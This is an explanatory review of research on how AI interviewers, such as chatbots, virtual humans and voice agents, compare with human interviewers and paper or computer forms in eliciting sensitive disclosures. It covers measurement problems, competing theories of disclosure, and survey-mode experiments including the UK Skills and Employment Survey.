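# How AI interviewers change what people disclose compared with human interviewers

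## What is compared, and how disclosure and honesty are measured

An AI interviewer is a program that asks a person questions and reacts to the answers, through text, voice, an animated figure or a robot. Survey researchers and clinicians have tried such programs in work that human interviewers used to do. According to *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), the hope that people will tell a machine what they would hide from a person is as old as the use of computers for communication. The research on whether they do is fairly messy, and much of the mess comes from researchers' choices about what to count as openness or honesty and what to compare the machine with.

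Patients with the same drinking habits may answer a routine health question differently depending on how it is asked. For example, a doctor can ask aloud how often a patient has six or more drinks on one occasion. The patient can also answer that question by ticking a box on a paper form, typing a reply to a chatbot, or talking to a virtual human, which is an animated on-screen character that speaks, listens and shows facial expressions.

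Some of the difference can come from how the interviewer asks the questions. Williams, Achtmeyer and colleagues (2013), in *Factors underlying quality problems with alcohol screening in routine care*, watched staff at nine clinics of the US Veterans Health Administration screen patients for unhealthy drinking 74 times. The staff looked uncomfortable and mostly did not read the questions as written. In separate interviews, staff at other clinics said they changed the wording to put patients at ease. Commenting on a related study, Friedmann, in *Clinical Reminders Insufficient to Implement Alcohol Screening*, noted that clinicians often accepted vague replies and inferred or suggested the answer. A paper form has the same wording for everybody, so the doctor and the form could produce different figures even if no patient felt any shame.

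Patients feel shame and edit what they say. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a review of decades of survey research, concludes that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on the situation and on whether the person has anything embarrassing to report.

*Personally speaking* (Ferland, Qu and Koutstaal, 2026) defines disclosure as voluntarily sharing information about oneself, which does not require the information to be correct. Truthfulness is whether an answer fits the facts, or at least what the person believes. A patient who tells a chatbot a long, moving story about a drinking problem he does not have will seem very open, while one who truthfully answers "never" when asked about drinking, and says no more, discloses almost nothing.

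Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. People under-report what others frown on and over-report what others admire, as Krumpal (2011) explains in *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys*. The size of the bias varies a lot. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) cites early American election surveys in which respondents overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points, and a review in which 30 to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-reported their use. The paper's own analysis of 30 years of experiments found that the bias is typically below 10 percentage points, and near zero on some topics.

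A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked (face to face, by telephone, on a form, through a chatbot) rather than by who is in the sample. Embarrassment is only one cause. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people round numbers more when they speak than when they type, and mentions a concern that people who hear a long list of options favour those at the beginning or the end. A voice agent and a web form could therefore produce different estimates of how much alcohol a town drinks even if people were equally candid with both.

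The last term, audience, means anyone the speaker believes will see the answer, now or later. Blair and colleagues argue that a question's sensitivity distorts an answer only when four conditions hold together. The person has an audience in mind, believes that this audience can learn the answer at least roughly, believes that it prefers a particular answer, and expects some bad consequence from giving a different one. The audience may be the interviewer, a spouse within earshot, the sponsor of the survey, the police, or even the respondent himself. A patient who types to a chatbot no longer faces the doctor, but if he thinks the doctor will read the transcript later, all four conditions may hold as strongly as before.

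### The measures

Counting words is the easiest way to measure disclosure. In a typical study, *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, caregivers talked to a robot, and the researchers timed each recording in seconds and used speech recognition to count the words. Length is objective but a rather poor measure of content. Ferland and colleagues had 33 people plan their day with a spoken assistant that a researcher secretly operated from another room (the Wizard-of-Oz method). The correlation between how much people said and how many personal disclosures they made was 0.45, which leaves about four fifths of the variation unexplained. An interviewer that asks more follow-up questions will also collect more words, regardless of how the respondent feels about it.

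Surveys more often measure disclosure by what people admit to, such as the share who report drug use, shoplifting or heavy drinking. This is close to what a doctor or statistician wants to know, and every kind of interviewer can ask the same questions. The measure has a weakness, discussed below.

Rated intimacy is meant to measure how personal a statement is. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a language model sorted chatbot users' messages into three levels, from no mention of the user up to sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, and agreed with human annotators 92% of the time. That agreement is good, but the ratings measure how sensitive a message sounds, not whether it is true, so an invented confession would score as high as a real one.

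Findings can depend on which property of speech researchers measure. Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, concluded from three laboratory experiments that people on the whole disclose more to a human than to a robot or a voice assistant. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics* (2025) instead examined themes and wording, and found them much the same across the same three kinds of listener.

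Many studies skip the talk and ask people how willing or comfortable they are. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents to a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable discussing topics like crime and personal finances with an AI interviewer as with a human one. Such ratings are cheap to collect, and they can part ways with behaviour in either direction:

- *Let's talk about it! subjective and objective disclosures to social robots* reports early results in which people thought they had disclosed more to a human than to a robot or a conversational agent, while the content of what they said showed no difference.
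- In *Disclose with Care* (2026), researchers tested three versions of an interview chatbot. Comfort did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.26), yet people who had an AI's help in editing their answers left substantially less identifying information in them than people who edited alone.
- Some participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) felt less social pressure with no human listening. Without a human to engage, some also put in less effort and gave shallower answers.

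Impression-management scales measure honesty less directly. Gratch and colleagues used the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, in which people rate their agreement with flattering statements such as "I never regret my decisions". Few people can honestly agree with many of these, so a high score suggests that someone is trying to look good. Respondents do not see what the scale is for, which makes the score harder to fake than an answer to a question about honesty. But the score reflects the mood in which people answer, and someone with a low score may still have reported only half their drinks. Although their abstract refers to "obtaining truthful patient information", Gratch and colleagues concede that they had only participants' reports of their inclination to disclose and no objective measure of disclosure.

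The remaining measure is a check of answers against independent validation records, such as grade transcripts or laboratory tests. It is the only measure listed that directly tests truthfulness, but such records are scarce. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) cites a review of over 35 years of research on one family of questioning techniques, which found only six studies that checked each individual's answer. Höglinger and Jann knew of five later ones. Some of those studies included only people who had done the thing in question, so they could detect false denials but not false admissions. Researchers also cannot tell from a record whether a false answer is a lie or a lapse of memory, and no records exist for loneliness or political opinion.

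### Is a higher report a truer one?

Without records to check answers against, survey researchers usually assume that people hide embarrassing behaviour, so the method that gets more of them to admit it is closer to the truth. Höglinger and Jann call this the more-is-better assumption, and it is a sensible default for heavy drinking or drug use. It is less reliable when some people feel pressure to overreport and others to underreport. The standard example is the number of sexual partners, where this pressure may differ between men and women, so a higher number could be truer for one group and less true for the other.

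The more serious problem is that a count of reports doesn't show how many are true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people have done something embarrassing. A human interviewer hears about it from 60% of those 200, and also from 2% of the other 800, who misunderstand the question or answer carelessly. That makes 120 + 16 = 136 reports. An AI interviewer asks a similar group the same question and gets 176 reports. At least two quite different explanations fit the total of 176.

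| | True reports (of 200) | False reports (of 800) | Total reports | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 120 (60%) | 16 (2%) | 136 | 904 |
| AI interviewer, more honest admission | 160 (80%) | 16 (2%) | 176 | 944 |
| AI interviewer, more false reports | 120 (60%) | 56 (7%) | 176 | 864 |

An AI interviewer could produce the same survey total by raising honest admission from 60% to 80% or by raising false reports from 2% to 7%. In the first case, it is clearly the better instrument. In the second, it elicited no more honest admissions and misclassified 40 more people than the human interviewer did. Researchers need a validation record for each person to distinguish the two cases.

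In general, let π\* be the true share of people who have done the thing, *a* the share of those who admit it, and *f* the share of everyone else who report it falsely. The share who report it is then

π = π\**a* + (1 − π\*)*f*

and the bias, π − π\*, equals (1 − π\*)*f* − π\*(1 − *a*). False reports push the figure up, false denials pull it down, and the two can cancel. An AI interviewer that heard exactly 200 reports would look perfect against the known total, and yet 80 of the 200 could be false. The problem gets worse for rare behaviour. With 200 in 1,000, one extra percentage point of false reports adds as many people as four points of honest admission. With 50 in 1,000, it adds as many as nineteen.

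More admissions can include more false ones, as Höglinger and Jann found when they tested a questioning technique rather than an AI interviewer. They offered online workers two dollars for correctly predicting a die roll and let them keep the prediction private. One in six should win by chance, so the surplus of winners showed that about 25% had cheated. When later asked directly, fewer than 5% admitted it. Other participants answered through the crosswise model, in which a person considers two yes-or-no questions, one about cheating and one about a parent's birthday, and says only whether the two answers match. This produced an estimate of just over 15%, which looks much better than direct questioning if higher reports are assumed to be more honest. The crosswise model did get more cheaters to admit cheating, nearly 30% against 10%, but it also misclassified about 11% of honest players as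 cheaters. In a second game, where players could tell that the computer might log the roll, the true rate was about 5%. Direct questioning matched that rate, while the crosswise model overestimated it by about 8 points. *Nothing but the truth?*, a later study of the same technique, attributes such errors to people who do not follow the complicated instructions and pick an answer at random.

AI interviewers have simpler instructions, but they can produce false reports in their own ways. Tirumala and colleagues cite an average error rate of about 10.9% of words for real-time speech recognition, and a misheard "never" could cause a teetotaller to be recorded as a drinker. They also mention a study in which text chatbots with a more conversational style elicited more self-disclosure but also slightly more social desirability bias. If that finding holds up, people can disclose more while being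 less truthful in the same conversation.

### What the AI is up against

The claim that people "tell AI more" is incomplete without saying who or what AI is being compared with. Studies use at least three different comparisons, which reviews and headlines tend to treat as the same.

An AI interviewer differs from a face-to face human interviewer in nearly every way, including body, facial expressions, wording and pace. Researchers can hold some of these constant. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the experimenter followed the same script as the robot and the voice assistant and stayed silent while participants spoke, which made the human interviewer behave a little like a robot. Comparing an AI with a face-to-face human still matters most for a clinic that must choose between a nurse and a kiosk, though a difference in the results wouldn't show what caused it.

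When an AI and a human interview people over the same channel, both by telephone or both in typed chat, physical presence cannot explain a difference in what people disclose. Gratch and colleagues went further and showed every participant the same virtual human, telling some that a computer controlled it and others that a person in another room did. A difference between those groups suggests that people's beliefs about their audience affect what they disclose, but it cannot be used to estimate how either group would have answered a doctor in person.

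AI interviewers can also be compared with a plain form, and this is the comparison most likely to show that the AI has no advantage. A form has no interviewer to impress, and computers were presenting forms long before chatbots. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Tourangeau and Smith, 1996) compared interviewers with two kinds of computer questionnaire that respondents completed themselves. If patients report their drinking as fully on a form as to a chatbot, then the chatbot's advantage over the doctor comes from the doctor's absence, and a paper form would work as well. Gratch and colleagues noted in 2014 that nobody had yet directly compared rapport-building virtual humans with ordinary self-administered questionnaires, and they thought a humanlike figure might even bring back some of the impression management that a form avoids. Friedmann's remedy for the clinics where staff garbled the drinking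 questions was to let patients fill in the answers themselves, on paper, with laminated cue cards or on a computer.

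## Why people might tell a machine more, or less

A patient who fills in a drinking questionnaire alone avoids two pressures, because nobody is in the room with him and nobody is following his answers as he writes. Gratch and colleagues call the effect of having another person in the room "mere presence", and the effect of thinking that somebody is observing and judging the answers at that moment "mere belief". A paper form removes both, and so does an AI interviewer if the patient is alone with it. Other theories give reasons why people might disclose more or less to a chatbot than on a form.

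### Nobody in the room, nobody judging

Presence and belief usually go together, but researchers can separate them. Gratch and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Joinson in which people who talked by computer from different rooms felt more anonymous, and disclosed more, than people who talked face to face. They still knew a human was on the other end, so the setup removed only presence. A survey technique from Turner and colleagues removes belief instead. The interviewer asks the question in person, and the respondent writes the answer on a separate sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will open the envelope later.

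The envelope result suggests that people can be less inhibited by someone who will read their answers later than by someone who is present. This is encouraging for AI interviewers whose transcripts a human will eventually read. But it may not hold when the reader is the respondent's doctor, because the survey clerk who opens an envelope is usually a stranger.

Gratch and colleagues tested mere belief in the experiment already described by changing only who people thought controlled the virtual human. Fear and keenness to look good differed between the two groups in the predicted direction. No difference would have counted against the theory. To test mere presence, which is harder, the researchers propose having someone sit in the room for half the interviews and telling every participant that a human operates the virtual human. Otherwise the bystander would change what people believe about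 being observed as well as who is in the room.

If people hold back because they fear judgment, those who fear it most should be helped most by talking to a machine. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) reports that socially anxious people revealed more, and more intimate, information to a virtual human than to a real person on video, while less anxious people showed no such difference. An average across both groups could therefore hide a benefit for socially anxious people.

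Online disinhibition is the tendency of people to be less restrained when they communicate through a screen. The idea originally described people talking to other people, so by itself it doesn't explain why someone would tell a chatbot more than a doctor who types. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, proposed a further effect, "machine-mediated disinhibition", in which people relax because the chatbot cannot judge them.

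In one study, 373 people imagined a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Everyone imagined the same question, coming from either a doctor in person, a doctor on a chat screen or a chatbot labelled as AI. Participants felt about equally uninhibited in all three conditions, but their average willingness to disclose was highest with the doctor in person (4.78), lower with the doctor on a screen (4.23) and lowest with the chatbot (3.85).

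The abstract's conclusion that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans is too broad, because the difference between the chatbot and the doctor on a screen was not statistically significant (p = 0.150). The on-screen doctor also did not seem very human to participants, whose average agreement that they had chatted with a machine was 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot condition. The whole consultation was imaginary, so nobody actually disclosed anything. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people expect to be more open in person, but weak evidence about whether a machine is worse than a human on the same screen.

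### Is the information safe with a machine?

People may want to keep a fact private even if they aren't ashamed of it. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), Sundar and Kim studied the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. They had 160 online workers book a flight through either a human or a machine chat agent, which then asked for a credit card number. The workers were more willing to give it to the machine.

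Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* suggests that people may think machines do not gossip or plan to use their data unlawfully. As this explanation predicts, the preference for machines was much stronger among participants who held this belief, and the type of agent made no difference among those who did not. However, participants only reported whether they intended to hand over a card number. A card number is also not embarrassing, so the experiment is about fear of theft, and it is a stretch to apply it to heavy drinking.

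The privacy calculus is a theory in which people weigh the benefit of disclosing something against the exposure it brings. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short paper on conversational interfaces, describes a broader version that also counts the risk of being judged. Applied to data, the calculus gives people a reason to tell an AI interviewer less, because a program can keep every word and the user often has little idea who else will see it. Someone who relies on the machine heuristic will reach the opposite conclusion about the same chatbot, so both theories can be right about different people.

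A direct test would tell people different things about how their answers are stored and who can see them, using both human and AI interviewers. The theory would fail if this made no difference to what they disclosed. Much of the evidence is less direct. In *Tapping into Key Drivers*, 216 people imagined giving health information to ChatGPT and were less likely to provide more revealing information. Because the study compared kinds of information, it cannot show that the machine made people hold back. They would probably also tell a nurse less about more revealing matters.

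In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) observed what 222 participants actually disclosed to a chatbot. Privacy concerns reduced disclosure, as the calculus predicts, but the effect was weaker for highly sensitive information, where one might expect it to be strongest. Trust in the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose more. Zhang and Zhu conclude that actual disclosure works differently from the intention to disclose. If they are right, the results on credit cards and imaginary consultations deserve much less weight.

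### Computers as social actors

All of these theories assume that people treat a machine differently because they know it is a machine. In the 1990s, Nass and his colleagues argued that this knowledge matters much less than one would think. According to their "computers are social actors" account, which Reeves and Nass developed in a 1996 book, people also apply the social rules of human conversation to computers. The proposed explanation is that people respond "mindlessly" to social cues, such as speech or turn-taking, without considering what produced them.

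The best-known example is politeness toward a computer tutor. People evaluate the tutor more favourably in its presence than away from it, and can do so without being aware of it (recounted in Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007). If this account holds for interviews, people should disclose about as much to a machine as to a human. It would also help explain why a humanlike figure could bring back impression management, as Gratch and colleagues worry, because a person who is polite to a tutoring program may also try to impress an interviewing program.

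*Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) describes the usual method in research on social responses to computers. Researchers take a well-established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and find a similar result. This can show that people apply a social rule to computers, but unless the study also tests people interacting with people, it can't show that they apply the rule as strongly to computers.

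Shechtman and Horowitz therefore changed only the belief. They had 130 students discuss by text which items would best help them survive in a desert. Every student received scripted replies from the same program, but some thought they came from another student in the next room. If people responded to social cues alone, the two groups should have behaved alike. They did not:

| | Told it was a computer | Told it was a person |
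|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 27.9 | 34.9 |
| Seconds spent per comment | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Remarks to do with the relationship, including hostile ones | 2.8 | 11.9 |

The last row counts remarks such as compliments, questions to the partner and small personal admissions. This is strong evidence against the claim that people treat computers just as they treat people, but weaker evidence about sensitive disclosure, because people have little to hide when ranking a flashlight against a litre of water.

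Machines have also changed since CASA theory was developed. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, rejects the theory for the kind of machine it was first applied to. That leaves open whether it applies to a program that holds a fluent conversation.

### Rapport and effort

Gratch and colleagues define rapport as the harmony, fluidity, synchrony and flow that people feel in a conversation, and they cite medical research in which it encourages honesty. A paper form has no rapport, and researchers disagree about whether a chatbot has enough. Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, say that people value chatbots for not judging, but that chatbots lack the empathy needed to build trust and rapport. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI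 chatbots introduced as human*, reports that people in that team's experiment disclosed more, and felt better supported, when they believed the chatbot was a human.

Part of rapport is feeling understood. Someone who thinks a program can't understand grief may see little point in describing their grief to one. The theory therefore predicts that people will go into less depth with a machine. It would be weaker if people went into just as much depth with a listener they thought understood nothing.

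Another part is reciprocity. Social penetration theory holds that people grow closer as they exchange more personal information. A program has no personal history, but it can easily write as if it had one. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), students answered personal questions and read a partner's answers, which either a human or a language model had written in advance. All the students in this part of the study thought that the partner was human. The model's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and social life than the human answers, and students who read them also used more such words than students who read human answers. The difference was small (an average of 34.8 on this index, against 33.3) and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

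People may be less inclined to reciprocate personal disclosures when they know these come from a machine. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes the findings on machine self-disclosure as mixed: one chatbot that disclosed things about itself got users to share deeper thoughts over time, but another's deep disclosures failed to create intimacy.

Rapport could also make people less honest if they start to care about making a good impression on the machine. Gratch and colleagues mention a study by Vardoulakis in which social desirability bias grew over time among patients who talked with a virtual human and shrank among those who used a text-based system.

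People may also say less to a machine because they make less effort. A one-line reply can seem rude when a person has taken the trouble to ask, but people may not feel they owe a program a full answer. In another part of the study by Kleinert and colleagues, students read the same partner answers, but some were told that the partner was an AI. Those students wrote about 182 words on average, against 198 for students who thought the partner was human, and felt less close to the partner. Yet the index of personal language was almost the same in the two groups, at 34.1, so they seem to have written less without becoming more guarded. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* attributes the difference to effort.

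Short answers alone can't prove that people are being lazy, since a frightened person also writes less. A better test would compare the length of answers to harmless and embarrassing questions. Laziness should shorten both, while fear should mostly shorten answers to the embarrassing questions.

### Different theories, different outcomes

*Digital Confessions* (2024) reports an experiment with 286 people in which those who talked to a chatbot feared judgment less than those who talked to a human, but also trusted their partner less. The two groups rated their disclosures as equally intimate. The paper treats this as support for the idea that people react socially to computers. But if people reacted to the chatbot as they would to a human, fear and trust should have been equal too. It is at least as plausible that lower fear encouraged disclosure, lower trust discouraged it, and the overall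 result hid both effects because they roughly cancelled out.

In *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) found that people who vent to an AI may get emotional benefits comparable to those of venting to someone they believe is human. This casts doubt on the idea that people need a human listener to feel better, but it doesn't show how much they will disclose to either kind of listener.

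In the earlier example of the patient and his six drinks, fear of judgment affects whether he admits to them. Effort affects whether he adds that it happens mostly on Fridays, and rapport affects whether he mentions his divorce. His views on data security may decide whether he uses the chatbot at all. He could easily be more honest with the chatbot about the number of drinks but tell it much less about his life.

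None of this covers a patient who lies to keep his driving licence. He has the same reason to deceive a doctor, a form or a chatbot if the licensing authority will receive his answers in each case. His guesses about which answers work best with an AI may still change which lie he tells.

| Theory | Prediction | Design that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Mere presence | People hide less when nobody else is in the room | Tell everyone that a human operates the interviewer; vary whether a bystander is present |
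| Mere belief | People fear judgment less, and hide less, when they think no human is following | Keep the interviewer and the empty room the same; vary who people think controls it |
| Online disinhibition | People open up more through a screen, even to a human | Compare a human in person with a human on a screen; add a chatbot to see if a machine has a further effect |
| Machine heuristic | People who think machines are secure entrust more to them | Measure that belief; assign people to a human or a machine agent |
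| Privacy calculus | People disclose less when they expect more exposure | Vary what people learn about storage and access, for human and AI interviewers |
| Computers as social actors | People disclose, and try to look good, about equally with both | Give everyone the same replies; vary the label and look for equal behaviour |
| Rapport and felt understanding | People go less deep with a listener that seems not to understand or reciprocate | Keep the questions the same; vary the interviewer's empathy and self-disclosure |
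| Effort | People give a machine shorter answers on any subject | Vary the label; compare answer length on harmless and embarrassing questions |

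## Survey experiments from before language models

Survey researchers were replacing interviewers with computers decades before computers could hold a conversation. The early programs showed fixed questions on a screen, or played them through headphones, and stored the typed answers. They mostly couldn't react to an answer, so they are a good baseline for judging the effect of a chatbot's ability to converse.

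### A computer instead of an interviewer

*Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Each compared a computer form with a face-to-face interview, a paper form or both, and asked for something personal or unflattering, from criminal records to consumer complaints. The effect size for each experiment, *d*, is the difference in average disclosure between the two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. The average *d* was 0.33, with more disclosure on the computer forms. If disclosure follows a bell curve, a typical person in the computer group disclosed more than about 63% of people in the other group.

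That average mixes two different comparisons. People disclosed more on a computer than to an interviewer, by 0.62, but more than on paper by only 0.20. The typical computer user disclosed more than 73% of the people who faced an interviewer and more than 58% of those who answered on paper. Taken at face value, about two thirds of the computer's advantage over an interviewer comes from removing the interviewer, which paper also does. The split is rough because the two figures come mostly from different experiments.

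| Experiments in which... | Average effect (*d*) |
|---|---|
| the computer replaced a face-to-face interview | 0.62 |
| the computer replaced a paper form | 0.20 |
| the questions were sensitive | 0.35 |
| the questions were not sensitive | 0.16 |
| respondents sat alone at the computer | 0.26 |
| other people were present | 0.15 |
| publication fell in 1969–1982 | 0.63 |
| publication fell in 1983–1986 | 0.28 |
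| publication fell in 1987–1991 | 0.44 |

Most of these figures fit the theory that people hold back because they fear judgment. Computers increased disclosure more on sensitive questions, and more among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. Being alone also seemed to increase disclosure, though that difference was only marginal (p = 0.10). But the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and when Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers, the overall average fell from 0.33 to 0.21.

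The advantage also shrank over the years, with significantly smaller effects in experiments from 1992 to 1994 than in those from 1969 to 1982 or from 1987 to 1991. Students presumably knew computers better than other adults did, but they didn't show a smaller effect (0.29 against 0.16, not a significant difference). This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the advantage shrank because people became less naive about computers.

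Weisband and Kiesler raise the possibility that early programs often prevented people from changing earlier answers, whereas someone with a paper form could cross out an admission they regretted. Some of the extra disclosure of the 1970s may therefore have been accidental. A reply sent in a chat window can be just as hard to take back.

### A computer instead of paper

In *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned 1,690 males aged 15 to 19 in a national American survey to fill in a paper questionnaire or to use a computer that displayed each question and read it aloud. Estimates of sex with other males, injecting drugs and sex with people who inject drugs were at least three times as high among those who used the computer. The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (1998) reports computer-to-paper ratios of about 4 for sex between males,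 14 for sex with an injecting drug user, and 5.5 for often being drunk or high during sex with women.

Both groups answered by themselves, and neither had to tell an adult anything aloud, so this result does not compare a machine with a human. The relevant benchmark is the 0.20 average for computers against paper, and the result is much larger than that average would suggest.

The ratios look so large partly because the starting figures were tiny. On paper, only 1.5% reported sex with another male, according to IGF Culture Watch's *Kinsey, Computers and Kids* (1999). Even if half of the 1,690 had used paper, that would be about 13 people. A fourfold increase takes the figure to 6%. For behaviour this rare, it matters a great deal whether the extra reports are true. If 1.5% were the real rate, four to five in every hundred of the other boys would have had to report it falsely on the computer.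 Greater honesty seems the likelier explanation for most of the rise. Some teenage boys will certainly press the wrong key or answer as a joke, but they can joke on paper too, so the computer would have had to encourage a lot of extra joking.

People disclosed more on a computer than on paper, though neither involves telling a person. Weisband and Kiesler suggest that computer users may have an illusion of privacy, in which their answers seem to "disappear" into the machine. A completed paper form stays on the table, where somebody might pick it up. The recorded voice may also have helped boys who read poorly, which would improve their answers without making them more candid.

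*An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* found the reverse among 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota. They answered questions about drug use, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse, either on paper or on a computer, and those using paper reported more of most of these things. Among the computer users, those sitting very close to other students reported the least. A classmate can read a bright upright screen more easily than a sheet of paper, so a computer can be less private than paper in a school computer room.

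Later reviews also found little difference between computers and paper. In *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*, Dodou and de Winter (2014) pooled studies that used social desirability scales, like the one in Gratch and colleagues' experiment, and found practically no difference between computer and paper. Gnambs and Kaspar (2015), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, pooled reports of sensitive behaviour. People reported more on a computer, mainly when the behaviour was highly sensitive and when they answered individually rather than in groups. Having the questions read aloud did not clearly increase reporting further, so the voice is less likely to explain the result from the teenage boys.

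These two reviews are compatible, because someone with little to hide can score the same on a social desirability scale in either format while a drug user still prefers to answer on a computer. Both reviews compared ways of answering alone, so neither is evidence against the larger gap between computers and human interviewers.

### Did the extra admissions match the records?

Weisband and Kiesler counted disclosures, and Turner and colleagues counted reports of behaviour, but neither could check whether a particular respondent had told the truth. Totals can still show how much interviewers miss. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that face-to-face interviews about women's abortion history captured only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States. For abortion, this is a strong reason to expect higher reports to be more accurate, but it is little evidence of how an individual answers.

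Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, could check individuals. They surveyed recent university graduates about their time as students, including things a graduate might be proud of and things he might prefer to forget, and compared the answers with the university's records. They randomly assigned each graduate to one of three methods:

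- a telephone interview with a human, who read the questions from a computer
- an automated telephone call with a recorded voice
- a web form

Graduates reported more sensitive information on the web than to a human interviewer, and their web answers were more accurate. Results for the recorded voice fell in between. For this population and these questions, the assumption that more admissions mean more honesty was correct.

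The recorded voice is useful for understanding AI interviewers because it is a precursor of the AI telephone survey and separates two changes that the web form makes at once. Moving from a human caller to a recording removes the listener but keeps the telephone and the spoken question. Moving from the recording to the web form removes the voice and the telephone. Since accuracy improved across these steps, removing the listener may be only part of what helps. The second step is harder to interpret because people may simply find a question easier to answer when they can reread it.

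This result fits a little awkwardly with the earlier literature. *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, 2001) summarised that literature as suggesting that computers reduce or eliminate social desirability effects on highly sensitive topics, even when the computer has a voice. Those findings contradicted the "computers are social actors" account, which predicts that people will behave toward a computer with a voice as they would toward a human. The graduates' answers are consistent with a weaker version of that account, in which a voice reduces accuracy somewhat, but much less than a human interviewer does.

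The records have limits too. A poor grade is only mildly embarrassing, and the graduates already had their degrees, so they risked little by admitting one. Some may also have guessed that the university could look up their grades. People asked about a crime or an unrecorded illness have more to lose by admitting it and are less likely to be caught lying.

### Fourteen per cent or twenty-three?

Web forms are now routine, but people still answer them differently from how they answer interviewers. The UK Skills and Employment Survey has asked workers about their jobs since 1986, traditionally face to face. For the 2024 round, its researchers ran a parallel survey online, where 23% of workers said they were dissatisfied with their job, compared with 14% face to face. Guillaud (2026), in *Qui pose la question ?*, takes these figures from a *Financial Times* column by Sarah O'Connor. In the column,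 Francis Green, an emeritus professor who worked on the survey, attributes such differences to people sometimes being more positive when another human asks.

The gap is far too large to be sampling error. Dissatisfaction measured face to face fell from 17% in 2012 to 14% in 2024, while changing the method raised the figure by nine points. If the survey had gone entirely online in 2024 without the parallel run, British workers would have seemed to be getting much unhappier.

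But different people took part in the two surveys, according to the survey team's own analysis, *Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025). Interviewers visited randomly chosen addresses and completed 2,824 interviews, a response rate of 32% among eligible people. The online answers came from 1,892 members of a standing panel in Great Britain, including about a hundred who answered by telephone. The online response rate was about 5%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out of it.

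Despite the low figure, the online sample was closer than the interviewers' sample to the working population on basic characteristics before the final weighting. The interviewers had reached too few young people and Londoners and too many graduates. Weighting then matched both samples to the population on age, sex, occupation, region, education and ethnicity. The weighted samples also looked much alike on characteristics not used in the weighting, such as marriage, children and working from home.

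Butt and colleagues then controlled statistically for these and other characteristics. The number of questions showing a notable difference between the surveys barely changed, from 233 of 312 without the controls to 231 with them, although the size or significance of the difference changed for about a quarter of the questions. Differences in the measured characteristics therefore don't explain most of the differences between the surveys.

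The direction of the differences suggests that the interviewer affected people's answers. Before fieldwork, researchers had marked questions on which people might want to look good or sound positive. On 81% of the 167 questions in the test, the online group gave the less flattering or less positive answers, as predicted. The difference was statistically significant in that direction for 63% of the questions and in the opposite direction for 10%. Employees also refused to state their pay less often online (1.7%) than face to face (5.0%).

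However, notable differences also appeared on 49% of the questions that the researchers had expected the method not to affect. Some of these questions probably carried more social pressure than the researchers expected, such as yes-or-no questions about whether people could speak freely at work. Other gaps may reflect unmeasured differences between the samples. The panel members had typically completed three earlier surveys, and practice may change how people answer. The surveys also ran over different periods, and the online one came in two parts a few weeks apart. The study compared the two surveys carefully, but it was not an experiment because nobody had randomly assigned people to a method.

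If the nine-point gap came entirely from who answered, dissatisfied workers would have to be about 1.8 times as likely as satisfied ones to end up in the online sample, even among people of similar age, education and occupation. This assumes that both groups were equally willing to be interviewed at home. A difference that large seems unlikely, but with a 5% response rate, selection could explain some of the gap.

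A randomised experiment gives a better idea of how the interviewer affects answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Effect of Mixed-Mode Survey Designs on Item Measurement*, Wright, Tomova and colleagues (2026) recruited people aged 20 to 40 in England before telling them how they would be interviewed. Of the 1,692 who took part, 582 used a web form, 565 met an interviewer in person and 545 spoke to one by video. Answers to most questions differed little or not at all. The largest difference was in life satisfaction, which web respondents rated 0.27 standard deviations lower than people interviewed in person (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.38). Web respondents also reported more depression, by 0.25 standard deviations.

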